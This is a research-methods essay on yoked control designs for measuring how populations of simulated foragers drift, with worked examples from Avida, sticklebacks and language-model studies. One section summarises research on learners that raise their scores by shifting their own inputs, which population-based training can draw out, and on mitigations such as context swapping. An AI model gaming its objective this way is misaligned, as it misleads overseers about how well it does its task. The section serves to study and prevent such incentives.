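The disadvantage of replayed states is that they can't adjust to a new agent. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded traffic around a car that had left its recorded path, and the car collided in 83.46% of 2,636 scenarios. The scenarios were selected because the vehicles would get in each other's way, so ordinary driving would produce fewer collisions. In *SimNet* (2021), a driving program had 60 rear collisions in replayed traffic and two in simulated traffic that could respond. Some of the 60 happened because the program drove slightly slower than the original driver and the replayed car behind did not brake. Replaying menus of fruit causes less trouble than replaying traffic because the fruit doesn't need to react to the agent.

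Replaying transition rules lets the environment respond to the agents in it. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) concerns tasks that depend partly on an outside process, such as wind pushing a simulated walker or jobs arriving at a group of servers. Two learners can receive the same jobs at the same times and still end up with different queues. An experimenter could similarly replay the rate at which fruit regrows, which the author population may have reduced by damaging the trees, and let the yoked foragers deplete their own stock. The amounts of food would always be consistent, but the yoked population would again cause some of its own scarcity.

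Replaying observations removes a yoked agent's control over its own view as well as over the environment, which is more than the question requires. On a grid, a yoked forager might step left and see what the recorded forager saw when it stepped right. The kittens that rode in the carousel lacked control over their view in the same way. *DriveE2E* (2025) avoids this problem by replaying the other vehicles around a car but generating the car's view from its actual position.

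Some experiments do need to break the link between an agent's action and what it observes next. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents to communicate in single symbols, and each agent also received an echo of the symbol it had sent. In their yoked control, the echo is a symbol that the same agent sent in a different episode. The agent still receives its usual mixture of symbols, but they are unrelated to what it just sent. This control suits a study of whether agents monitor their own messages, but in the forager experiment it would add a second difference between the populations.

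When the experimenter replays whole experiences, the yoked agents do not act at all. Ostrovski and colleagues trained passive networks this way, using another network's games. On average, the passive network came to prefer a different move from the active one in more than three-quarters of situations, but it could not try its preferred moves during training and learn from the results. The passive network did relatively better when the active network made more random moves, which gave it evidence about more of the alternatives. A gap between the two networks can therefore come from the passive network's lack of practice. Selection also could not act on foragers yoked in this way, since each would have the same energy total as the author forager whose life it received.

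For the forager experiment, it is best to replay states as menus of options. The yoked foragers make their own decisions and experience the results, but they can't change which options they are offered.

### What happens to the yoked foragers' own actions

Yoked foragers will sometimes try to change their environment. For example, suppose any forager can spend a meal experimenting, and a successful experiment adds a recipe to the store. When a yoked forager tries this, the researcher can block the action, ignore its result or overwrite the result later.

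A blocked forager cannot experiment, so it has fewer ways to waste a meal than an author forager, which might raise its energy total. Blocking also makes the replay harder to check, because even a perfect copy of the author population would have to act differently at the moment of invention.

If the experimenter ignores the result instead, the forager uses up the meal and the store doesn't change. Similarly, the yoked dogs could press their panels, but the presses did nothing. Ignoring the result is the better option for recipes, provided that foragers in both populations give up the same amount to experiment. The simplest way to ensure this is to have every experiment use up one meal and produce no food, even when it succeeds. An author population's new recipe then becomes available from the next meal, and the yoked population receives it from the recording at the same time.

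Overwriting lets the action take effect until the next update restores the recorded state. If updates are far apart, a yoked population could live for generations with a recipe of its own, so overwriting is acceptable only if updates are frequent.

Food is harder to replay because yoked foragers have to eat, which changes the stock. Suppose an author population begins a season with 1,000 fruit and eats 500, while 200 more grow. The recorded stock at the end of the season is therefore 700. If the yoked foragers eat 700 in the same season, they should have 500 left, but the replay restores the stock to 700. If they eat only 300, they should have 900 left, but the replay removes 200. The yoked foragers therefore start the next season with the same stock whether they overeat or save food.

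Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, found a similar effect in a simulated stock market. They replayed real orders from one morning and added a trader who bought twice as many shares as were on offer at the best price. The price jumped, then moved back towards its recorded course as the old orders kept arriving. In a second simulation, 100 artificial traders could respond to the purchase, and the price settled at a new level. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) points out that a market replay becomes less realistic the more the added trader does.

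Menus avoid the problem of restored food. At its 37th meal, forager 12 in generation 40 of the yoked population receives the menu that forager 12 in generation 40 of the author population had at its 37th meal. The software should number the foragers at random at birth, so that no family gets better menus than another. Whether a yoked forager takes or leaves the fruit doesn't change the food that it or any other forager is offered later. The yoked foragers therefore can't overharvest, which may affect how they behave.

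### Checking the replay

The first check is an exact replay. The experimenter copies the author population as it was at the start, gives the copy the same random draws and runs it on the recording. Every menu, choice and energy total should match the original. A perfect match shows that the software works but doesn't show whether causing the change affects drift. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study of why software agents fail at tasks, uses a similar check. Before the researchers change anything, their program repeats every recorded action and verifies that every observation matches byte for byte.

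Both runs can start from the same random seed and still not match. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why with a simulated epidemic. Most simulations take random numbers in order from a single list. If person 1 becomes infected, the program uses the next number to set how long the infection takes to show. If a vaccine prevents the infection, the program skips that step, and person 2 receives the number that would have gone to person 1. Person 2 may then fall ill or stay well only because the numbers shifted.

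Random draws can also shift in a replay even if the foragers behave identically. In the author run, the program draws random numbers to decide how much fruit grows. In the yoked run, it reads the amount of fruit from the recording and skips those draws, so every later draw gets a different number. Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, which keeps the number the same whatever else the program has done. For a forager, the label could combine the generation, the forager's number, the meal and the purpose of the draw.

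The experimenter has to decide what counts as the same event. In another of Buffalo and colleagues' examples, a patient has an appointment, but a different health worker turns up. The experimenter could attach the patient's luck to the appointment or to that particular pair of people, and would be studying a different question in each case. For the foragers, attaching luck to the meal is simpler than attaching it to a particular fruit, because both populations have the same meals even when they eat different things.

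The second check is to make some yoked foragers behave as the author foragers never did, for instance by eating only leaves or by experimenting at every meal. The menus should still follow the recording. An exact replay can't test whether the yoked population still influences its environment, because a perfect copy of the author population would change the environment just as the original did. The two runs would match even if the experimenter had not removed that influence.

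Language-model agents may fail the first check even when the replay is correct. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents play Werewolf, a game in which players talk and then vote to eliminate suspects. They saved 30 games at the start of each day, then replayed the days both with one player's messages reworded and with no rewording. In the replays with no rewording, 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of the targets chosen at night still differed from the original game, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The largest difference they found between kinds of rewording was about 4 percentage points, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without the unaltered replays, the researchers could easily have mistaken the model's ordinary variation for an effect of wording.

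### Hosts and parasites in Avida

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) is the closest precedent for the complete design. The experiments used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Some programs are hosts, which obtain resources by performing any of nine logic functions. Others are parasites, which can infect a host only if they perform at least one of the same functions. A successful parasite takes 80% of its host's processing time, so a host benefits from switching to a function that the parasites around it cannot perform.

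Zaman and colleagues asked whether this contest makes hosts more complex. They measured a function's complexity by the minimum number of NAND operations, a basic logical step, needed to perform it. The simplest functions need one, and the most complex, EQU, needs five. Each host's score is that of its most complex function, and the population's score is the average across hosts. Hosts received no extra resources for performing harder functions.

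The two main treatments had 50 runs each. In one, hosts evolved alone. In the other, the researchers introduced 400 parasites near the start, and the hosts evolved alongside them. Every run began with a single host that could perform only NOT, one of the simplest functions, and lasted 500,000 updates. An update is the time in which hosts execute an average of 30 instructions each. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 coevolving populations and in none of the populations without parasites.

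Coevolving parasites came to perform four or five functions each, so they could still infect host types that had become rare. Hosts could not escape for long by returning to an old function, so they had to evolve new ones, which were usually more complex.

In the terms of a yoked experiment, the coevolving hosts are the author population and the parasites are part of their environment. The hosts shape that environment because a parasite that can't infect them leaves no offspring. Zaman and colleagues saved all the genotypes in each coevolution run every 1,000 updates (about 16 generations of the original host). They then used these recordings in two more treatments with new hosts.

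In the frozen treatment, the parasites kept the mixture of genotypes recorded at the halfway point of a coevolution run. In the replay treatment, the mixture changed every 1,000 updates, as it had in the original run. When a parasite reproduced in either treatment, the software gave its offspring a genotype drawn at random from the recorded list instead of the parent's genome, so the new hosts could not influence which genotypes became common.

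| Parasites | Number introduced | Runs in which parasites died out | *U* compared with no parasites | *U* compared with coevolving parasites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coevolving | 400 | 12 of 50 | 2,304 | – |
| Frozen | 1,500 | 3 of 49 | 1,684 | 1,946 |
| Replayed | 1,500 | 30 of 50 | 1,529 | 1,908 |

The Mann-Whitney statistic, *U*, compares each population in one group with each population in the other. With 50 populations per group, there are 2,500 pairs, and *U* counts those in which the population from the more complex group scores higher, with ties counting as half. If the treatments made no difference, *U* would be about 1,250. Hosts facing replayed parasites were more complex than hosts without parasites in 61% of pairs (*p* = 0.034). Coevolving hosts were more complex than hosts facing replayed parasites in 76% of pairs. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the responses of hosts and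 parasites to one another played a major role in the evolution of complexity.

### Whether the Avida hosts met the same parasites

The two groups of hosts did not have the same exposure to parasites, as a yoked comparison requires. The replay fixed the proportions of the parasite genotypes but not the number of parasites, which could rise or fall depending on how many of the new hosts they infected. Zaman and colleagues also started the replay with 1,500 parasites instead of 400, because the recorded parasites were sometimes poorly adapted to the original host and might otherwise have died out at once.

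Parasites still died out in 30 of the 50 replay runs, including the 12 in which they had died out under coevolution. In the other 38, coevolving parasites had lasted to the end, but replayed parasites died out in 18. This is probably because the recorded parasites had adapted to the hosts of the original run, while the new hosts had evolved in other directions.

In another treatment, the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, and the hosts ended up much less complex than hosts that continued to coevolve. Some of the gap in complexity between the replay and coevolution treatments could therefore come from shorter exposure to parasites rather than from the parasites' failure to respond.

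The frozen treatment is some evidence against this explanation. Frozen parasites died out in only three of 49 runs, yet coevolving hosts were more complex in 79% of pairs. So early extinction can't account for that gap, although the number of frozen parasites could also vary. Zaman and colleagues are probably right that coevolution itself contributed, but the replay treatment doesn't give a clean estimate of how much.

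Leaving out the runs that lost their parasites would not solve the problem, because it would presumably remove the hosts that were best at escaping. A better replay would add or remove parasites at each update to match the recorded number of parasites, but not the number of infections, since avoiding infection is part of how hosts respond. Similarly, yoked foragers should receive the same menus as the author foragers but need not eat the same meals.

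Even with perfect yoking, the experiment would not have measured drift. Selection favoured complex hosts because they were better at escaping the parasites around them, but complexity was not an outer objective, and it doesn't show how far a host fell short of one. To measure drift, an experimenter would have to compare the resources the hosts obtained with the most they could have obtained among the same parasites.

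### Sticklebacks in second-hand tanks

With real animals, an experimenter can pass on the environment itself instead of a recording. In *Experimental evidence of an eco-evolutionary feedback during adaptive divergence*, Matthews, Aebischer and colleagues kept adult sticklebacks from a lake or a stream in outdoor tanks for about four months. They then removed the adults and put 32 young fish, half lake and half stream, into each of 20 tanks, including some that had never held adults. Young fish grew more slowly where adults had lived, and fewer survived where the adults had come from the stream. Young lake fish usually grew faster than young stream fish, but not in tanks that had held lake adults raised on plankton.

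Blain, Chavarie and colleagues (2022), in *A test of frequency‐dependent selection in the evolution of a generalist phenotype*, used the same two stages with 50 tanks and measured the food between the stages. Forty tanks had each held four adults for a month, and these contained less food than the ten that had held none. Half of the forty had held fish built more for feeding near the bottom and half fish built more for feeding in open water, but the researchers found no clear difference in the food the two kinds left. The kind of adult then had little effect on which young fish grew best and only a slight effect on which survived. Measuring the food let Blain and colleagues see that the young fish might never have faced very different conditions.

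Neither experiment is fully yoked. The young fish receive the tank as it was at the end, without the changes that led up to it, and they begin to alter it as soon as they eat. There is also no author group of the same age to compare them with.

### A checklist for equal exposure

An experimenter should decide how large a difference to tolerate on each of these points before looking at drift.

1. Compare the starting conditions, including the amount of food and the number of any other organisms.
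2. Compare amounts as well as proportions throughout the run. A yoked population can face the right mixture of parasites and far too few of them.
3. Check when each change arrived and how long it lasted. A recipe that arrives several generations late gives selection less time to act.
4. Look for anything that affected the author population but is missing from the recording.
5. Compare what the environment offered, and report separately what the agents took. Menus must match, but meals may differ.
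6. Make some yoked agents behave in ways that the author population never did, and confirm that the environment still follows the recording.
7. Count the runs in which part of the environment disappeared early, such as a parasite or a food, and keep those runs in the main comparison.
8. Run an exact replay and find the cause of the first mismatch. If the agents are too variable for an exact match, run several unaltered replays to measure how much they differ by chance.

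## Choosing the comparison groups

An experimenter can give a recorded environment to an exact copy of the population that produced it, to a copy that experiences different chance events, or to a population with a different history. Listing everything that determines a population's drift helps show what each comparison would test.

### Drift as a function of three inputs

In a simulation, drift depends on three things:

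*D* = *f*(*s*, *u*, *X*)

The starting state, *s*, includes every forager's inherited tastes. The random draws, *u*, determine, for example, which tastes mutate and which food a young forager tries first. *X* is the environment trajectory, the time-ordered record of everything outside the foragers that affects what they observe, gain or lose. The function *f* represents the whole program, which uses these inputs to simulate births and meals and then compute a drift score.

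An author population helps to make its own environment, so its *X* depends on its starting state and its draws, along with outside chance events such as the weather, *w*:

*X* = *g*(*s*, *u*, *w*)

*D*(author) = *f*(*s*, *u*, *g*(*s*, *u*, *w*))

An exact replay has the same *s*, *u* and *X* as the author run. At the first meal, each copied forager has the same tastes, luck and menu as the original, so it makes the same choice. It then reaches the second meal in the same state as the original, and so on through every generation. The copy's drift is therefore *f*(*s*, *u*, *X*), the same as the author population's, even though only the author population caused the change.

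Causal inference has a general version of this result. If an intervention sets a variable to the value it already had, the outcome should stay the same. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls this the consistency condition. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) describes a closely related property, composition, under which such an intervention leaves all other variables unaffected. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), composition holds in every structural causal model, which is a model that computes each variable from its causes and some chance inputs. The forager simulation is such a model, so composition applies to an exact replay, which sets variables to the values they already had.

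Some writers on causal inference have treated the rule as an assumption that rules out side effects of a treatment. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* argues that it is a theorem, and that it holds even when different versions of a treatment have different side effects. Inventing syrup and receiving it could be treated as two versions of one treatment. If one forager missed a meal to invent syrup and another received it without missing a meal, the two would have had different menus, and so a different *X*. The rule would still hold, but the replay would be faulty.

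So causing a change has no effect of its own on these foragers. It could have one only if the program gave them an extra input that differed between the author population and its copy. For example, the store might label each recipe "ours" or "delivered", and foragers might trust their own recipes more. Or the learning rule might add a reward whenever the software registered a forager as the cause of a new recipe. Memory alone wouldn't create a difference. A forager that remembers experimenting just before syrup appeared may conclude that it invented syrup, but its exact copy will have the same memory and wrongly conclude the same thing.

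### What "authoring a shift" can mean

The author population and its yoked partner can still differ if they have different random draws. Suppose that chance mutations soon make either sweetness or fullness the dominant taste in a population, with equal probability. Populations that favour sweetness invent syrup, and the others never do. The drift in each case, in units of energy, is as follows:

| Dominant taste | World with syrup | World without syrup |
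|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 525 | 50 |
| Fullness | 50 | 50 |

Author populations either favour sweetness and have syrup, or favour fullness and have none. Their average drift is (525 + 50) / 2 = 287.5. If copies of the same starting population receive the recordings with new random draws, all four combinations of preference and syrup are equally common, and the average drift is 168.75. Author populations therefore drift 118.75 more on average than yoked populations, even though the drift values in the table don't depend on who invented syrup.

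If *u*′ stands for the new draws, the difference is

*c* = average of *f*(*s*, *u*, *X*) − average of *f*(*s*, *u*′, *X*),

where *X* is always the environment that *s* and *u* produced. In the first average the draws that shaped the foragers also shaped their world, and in the second they did not. Both averages include the same range of draws and the same range of environments. If the draws and the environment each simply added something to drift, the two averages would be equal. A difference appears only when the draws that lead a population to make a certain environment also change how it responds to that environment.

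The phrase "authoring a shift" can therefore be misleading if it suggests that causing a change itself affects a population. A positive difference would mean that populations tend to make environments in which their own tastes lead them astray, while a negative one would mean that they tend to make environments that suit them. The second is a real possibility. In *Improved Adaptation in Exogenously and Endogenously Changing Environments*, Nahum, West and colleagues exposed digital organisms to altered environments and then returned them to the original one. The organisms often ended up fitter, especially after environments in which common types did worse than rare ones, so that conditions depended on the population itself. Testing whether that dependence produced the gains, or just the particular changes that came with it, would require a group that received the same changes replayed from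 a recording.

### Agents that recognise their own work

Language models may respond differently to text they wrote themselves. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts and measured how uncertain each was about what came next. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant.

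*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can distinguish what they intended to write from words that someone else put into their answer, apparently by checking the words against their own earlier internal activity. But the earlier studies it reviews disagree about whether models recognise their own text, and *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that they systematically fail to do so. These results may be compatible, since a model could be less uncertain when reading its own text and still be unable to identify who wrote it.

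An exact replay should still give a difference of zero, because this kind of recognition depends on the model and the text, which are both the same. But the recognition complicates the choice of other partners. A copy of the author model would probably process the recorded notes as its own, while a different model would not. A copy with new random draws might also detect that it did not write the archived notes.

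### Seven groups

In the table, *X*₀ is the wild environment and *X*\* is the recorded one in a different order.

| Group | Drift | In the forager experiment | What the comparison identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | *f*(*s*, *u*, *g*(*s*, *u*, *w*)) | Foragers invent recipes and use up fruit while the software records their menus | The reference for the other groups |
| Exact replay | *f*(*s*, *u*, *X*) | A copy with the same draws receives the recorded menus | Author minus exact replay must be zero, or the replay is faulty |
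| Re-seeded clone | *f*(*s*, *u*′, *X*) | A copy with new draws receives the recorded menus | Author minus clone: the effect of an environment tied to the population's own draws |
| Unrelated matched population | *f*(*s*′, *u*′, *X*) | Foragers that evolved separately under the same rules receive the recorded menus | Clone minus unrelated: whether the environment is also tied to inherited tastes |
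| Unchanged environment | *f*(*s*, *u*′, *X*₀) | A copy lives on leaves and fruit, and no recipe ever appears | Clone minus unchanged: the effect of meeting the new conditions |
| Time-shuffled replay | *f*(*s*, *u*′, *X*\*) | A copy receives the same recipes in a different order | Clone minus shuffled: whether the order of the changes matters |
| Second author | *f*(*s*, *u*′, *g*(*s*, *u*′, *w*)) | A copy with new draws invents its own recipes | How much the environments vary when the same population starts again |

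*Evolution in time-dependent fitness landscapes* sorts evolution into three classes: evolution in a constant environment, in a variable environment without feedback, and with feedback to the environment. The unchanged group belongs to the first class, every group on a recording to the second, and both author groups to the third. An experiment without yoking leaves out the second class.

### Where to fork the population

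The fork is the moment when the experimenter copies the author population. Anything that happened before it is part of *s*, which the clones share. If the foragers already have a strong taste for sweetness at the fork, every clone inherits it, so the author-clone difference won't reflect the match between that taste and syrup. An earlier fork puts more of the history in *u*.

A pilot with second author runs can help choose the moment. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, explain how to find out when a certain outcome became likely in an evolving population. The method is to save the population at several points and restart it many times from each, with the same settings but new random draws. They call these restarts replays, but each is a second author run, because only the starting state comes from the record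 and the environment develops afresh. They recommend restarting from a full snapshot instead of a few sampled individuals, because sampling can bias the results.

Ferguson and Lalejini point out that restarting runs explains little if all 50 runs from one starting state reach the same outcome, and that the method is most informative about rare outcomes. For the foragers, an outcome of intermediate probability would be better, because the author-clone difference in the two-taste example is 475 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of populations that come to favour sweetness and invent syrup. The difference is largest when *p* is one half, and falls to about 10 when only one population in 50 invents syrup.

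They also suggest saving storage by first running the populations without detailed records, then rerunning the interesting ones with the same random seed and recording switched on.

Second author runs have another use, if the software keeps the random draws aligned. Suppose that A and B are two author runs from one fork. The experimenter also runs A's draws in B's environment and B's draws in A's. The author-yoked difference is then half of

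(A in A's + B in B's) − (A in B's + B in A's).

Every set of draws and every environment appears once on each side of the comparison, so neither can create a difference between the sides by itself. In the two-taste example, the comparison gives (575 − 100) / 2 = 237.5 if only A comes to favour sweetness, and zero if A and B have the same taste. A and B have different tastes in half of all pairs, so the average is again 118.75.

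### Unrelated populations and shuffled recordings

Inherited history can matter even when selection is strong. In *Influence of Chance, History, and Adaptation on Digital Evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) moved clones of digital organisms into new environments. The clones adapted quickly, but their history still significantly affected their fitness, more so when the new environment resembled the old one. A world with syrup is quite similar to one without it, so the foragers' inherited tastes may well affect how they respond. Including an unrelated population helps to measure this effect.

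Every recording should be used equally often. In their study of communicating agents, Wu and Xiao gave each episode the messages from the previous episode in its batch, and gave the first episode those from the last. Similarly, each forager population could receive the recording made by the previous population in a list, provided that all of them evolved separately. Unrelated partners may differ in how strongly they respond to any change, which can bias the comparison. Ostrovski and colleagues tested both networks with independent starting weights and exact copies. The passive network did badly in both cases, so a mismatch at the start can't have been the only cause.

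A time-shuffled replay should change only the order of the recording. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to shuffle the log of past actions and scores that an agent uses to choose its next action. Swapping scores between actions changes which action the log implies is best, while moving each action together with its score changes only the order. The researchers trained two kinds of memory to pick the action with the highest total score. One added up the scores, and the other updated itself record by record. Both made the same choices from the original logs. Moving intact records changed none of the summing memory's choices, because a sum doesn't depend on order, but it changed between 54% and 80% of the other memory's choices, depending on the training run.

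For the foragers, shuffling whole generations of menus would make recipes vanish from the store and come back. A better method keeps the recorded arrival times and shuffles which recipe arrives at each. If syrup arrived in generation 40 and jam in generation 90, the shuffled replay delivers jam first. Both populations then have the same recipes by the end, when the experimenter compares them in the shared test environment. The experimenter can also run a check like the one with sums, because foragers whose learning and selection are switched off should score the same after either order.

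### What extra groups can rule out

Schulz (2026) used several comparison groups in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* to study how quickly small language models learn. Two identical copies of a model played a game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward if it answered B then A. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new game. The copy with control improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 points, where 100 points is one full reward.

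This is the author-clone comparison, but it measures learning speed instead of drift. The comparison alone doesn't show whether having control helped one copy or lacking control harmed the other. Schulz therefore added reference copies that learned nothing from rewards in the first game. Yoked copies later learned about as fast as these (0.56 points more, 95% interval −0.22 to 1.50), and copies with control gained 3.81 points more. So most of the difference came from the benefit of having control.

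But control had also changed what the copies practised. Those with control gave the rewarded answers in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and their twins did so in 634. When Schulz trained further copies on the same answers without the rewards, they gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, so practice could explain much of the benefit. In a second experiment, both copies of each pair trained on the same prescribed answers and received the same number of rewards. The rewards followed one pair of answers for the first copy and came at random for the second. The first copy learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, which practice can't explain.

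A difference between the author foragers and their clones might likewise come from what the author foragers learned to eat while a recipe was new. Forcing the clones to eat the same meals would stop selection from acting on the clones' own choices, so the experimenter should at least record what both populations eat and check whether diet explains the difference.

### Context swapping

None of the yoked groups can influence their environment, and this can affect behaviour by itself. Another comparison group, based on a method by Krueger and colleagues, could have an environment that still responds, but mostly to others.

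"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's inputs that the learner itself causes. A learner can sometimes improve its score by causing such a shift, without getting better at its task. The paper calls the incentive to do this hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it, given enough training. It introduces two small "unit tests" to find out which learning methods reveal the incentive.

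The first is their number-guessing problem. Guessing just above 0.5 instead of the intended zero adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it makes the other number perfectly predictable at the next step.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
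|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by one point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the learners to value only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect.

Ordinary learners passed both tests, but they often failed when the researchers added the outer loop of population-based training, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. This is partly because a learner's past cooperation raises its current score, so the outer loop copies that learner.

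Context swapping removes this advantage by rotating the learners. With *N* learners and *N* copies of the environment, each learner takes one step in a copy and then moves to the next. Suppose one learner cooperates and all the others defect. Without rotation, the cooperator earns 0 at each step while the others earn −½, so the outer loop favours it. With rotation, it keeps arriving where another learner has just defected, and earns −1. The learner that arrives after it earns ½. The cooperator now has the lowest score in the population, so the outer loop replaces it.

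Rotation brought the results of both tests back to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except in a population of only ten with replacement at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The researchers also tried Q-learning without an outer loop. This method estimates the value of each action from past rewards. From a specially chosen starting point, 10 of 30 learners came to cooperate most of the time, but none did with rotation.

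Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service where 20 recommenders each served a separate copy of a population with ten types of user. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users' interests changed when the recommenders were trained with population-based training, and it mainly hampered learning when they were not. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies start out the same but diverge, so each swap moves a recommender to users for whom different behaviour may be best.

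For the foragers, an experimenter could set up ten worlds, each with its own store of recipes and supply of fruit, and move each of ten populations to the next world after every generation. Each population then leaves its inventions mostly to other populations and lives mostly with what others have made. Because foragers start learning from scratch at birth, moving them between generations doesn't disrupt their learning. However, selection then acts across ten worlds, which may favour different tastes.

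The design has two limitations. Each population returns to its first world after ten generations, so it still has about a tenth of the influence on every world. The rotated populations also don't receive any author population's *X*. Ten populations with different tastes might together invent more recipes than one would, so the experimenter has to compare what each group was exposed to before comparing drift.

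### Later work on self-caused shifts

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the recommender experiment with 100 random seeds. Context swapping slowed learning at first, and users' interests changed less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests ended up changing more. They add that swapping can weaken the incentive but not remove it, because learners keep returning to the same environments.

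Their alternative is to score a learner as if its actions had not affected some protected part of the environment. They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is in the way on the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. If the score assumes that the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, pushing them gains nothing, and the agent takes the long path. If the person has fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to the change but has no reason to cause it.

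In the news service, the protected part was the users' interests. One version scored recommenders as if interests had never changed, and another as if they had changed in response to random recommendations. Every version reduced the change in interests compared with ordinary population-based training, with little loss of accuracy. But interests still changed, as they did even when all recommendations were random. Agents can therefore change their environment without having an incentive to, and a forager population with no incentive to invent syrup may still invent it by accident.

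*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) separates endogenous from exogenous changes in a predictive model's data and notes that one system may have both, as the foragers' world does. The yoked population receives a recording of both kinds of change, so the experimenter doesn't need to separate them to compare the populations.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats self-caused shift and goal misgeneralisation as separate failures. The term goal misgeneralisation describes an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, which are taken as given. Foragers with a strong taste for sweetness could show both failures by inventing syrup and then living on it. A re-seeded clone faces a shift it did not cause, so comparing it with the author population tests whether the two failures together are worse than misgeneralisation alone.

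### Which groups to run

The smallest useful experiment has four groups: author, exact replay, re-seeded clone and unchanged environment. Comparing clones with the unchanged group shows whether the new conditions increase drift, and comparing authors with clones shows whether drift differs when the conditions come from the population's own draws. The exact replay group needs only a few populations, since a single mismatch reveals a fault.

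A fuller experiment adds the other four groups. The second author is the most useful of these because it takes no more resources to run than a clone and allows the swapped comparison between A and B. It also shows whether a small author-clone difference arose only because every author population made nearly the same world.

The next group to include is unrelated populations, particularly if the fork was late. If authors and clones drift equally but unrelated populations drift much less in the same environment, that would suggest the environment is tied to tastes the foragers had before the fork. An experiment with only four groups would not detect this.

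The rotated group is worth adding if authors and clones differ, to check whether the difference remains when the environment can respond. The time-shuffled replay can wait until the experimenter has found that the new conditions affect drift, because it tests only whether the order of those conditions matters.

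## Bias when populations differ in susceptibility

A population's susceptibility is how much it drifts in response to a given amount of environmental change. Random assignment normally keeps differences in susceptibility from biasing a comparison, because it gives both groups about the same mix of subjects. But in 1964 the psychologist Russell Church argued that it does not prevent bias in yoked experiments, where random differences between subjects can create a systematic difference between the groups. This is the oldest objection to the yoked control, and Church came to believe that no change to the design could resolve it.

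### How random differences become a bias

The bias comes from an asymmetry between the partners, which *What does the headless cockroach remember?* (Willner, 1978) describes for shock avoidance. The shocks stop for both animals when the one with control makes the right response, but not when its yoked partner makes the same response.

Suppose a shock to a rat's leg makes the leg lift by reflex and stay up for ten minutes in sensitive rats but one minute in insensitive rats. None of the rats can learn. The rat with control receives a shock whenever its leg comes down, so its leg is up practically all the time. Its yoked partner receives the same shocks, and its leg is up just as much unless the rat with control is sensitive and the partner is insensitive. In that case, the partner receives one shock every ten minutes, and its leg is down for nine of them. With random pairing and equal numbers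 of each kind, this happens in a quarter of pairs. Rats with control therefore keep the leg up 100% of the time and yoked rats 77.5%. No pairing gives the yoked rat an advantage, so the errors can't cancel out across pairs.

In 1976 Church and Lerner pointed out that a similar difference can appear between animals that are alike. Grau and colleagues explain this "reactive model", in which legs respond mechanically but vary in how fast they fall. If each fall takes either two or four seconds, at random, the yoked leg will sometimes fall in two seconds while the leg of the rat with control takes four. The yoked leg then stays down for two seconds until the next shock lifts it, whereas the leg of the rat with control is always lifted as soon as it falls. On average the yoked leg is down for a sixth of the time, although the rats are identical and neither has learned anything.

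Church later reviewed these arguments and the replies to them. The bias could come from differences between subjects, variation within one subject, or variation in the effect of a shock or reward, and it could appear in studies of punishment, avoidance and reward. Church concluded that the flaws were serious and that changing the design could not correct them.

### The replies

Kimmel and Terrant discussed the problem in 1968, and psychologists were still arguing about it twenty years later. Gardner and Gardner (1988) claimed in *Feedforward versus feedbackward* that every experiment designed to isolate the effect of consequences contains an unavoidable error. The claim was part of a wider case against the view that rewards and punishments govern learning. The published replies included Wasserman's *Response bias in the yoked control procedure* (1988) and *The yoked control design is not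 the only test for reinforcement* (1988). Other experiments can test whether consequences matter, even if the yoked control design is flawed.

Church himself had suggested one such test, delaying the consequence of a response. If the link between the two matters, the delay should disrupt learning. Grau and colleagues tried this with their spinal rats. When they delayed both the start and end of each shock by 100 milliseconds, the rats with control stopped learning. Delaying only the start also disrupted learning, but delaying only the end had no effect.

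They also measured learning by the average time a leg stayed up after each lift, because the effects in the reactive model could not be mistaken for learning on this measure. In the model, a shock sometimes reaches the yoked leg while it is still up, which prolongs that lift. The model therefore predicts that rats with control will, if anything, make shorter lifts than yoked rats, but the lifts of rats with control grew longer. With very strong shocks, however, the rats with control behaved as the reactive model predicts.

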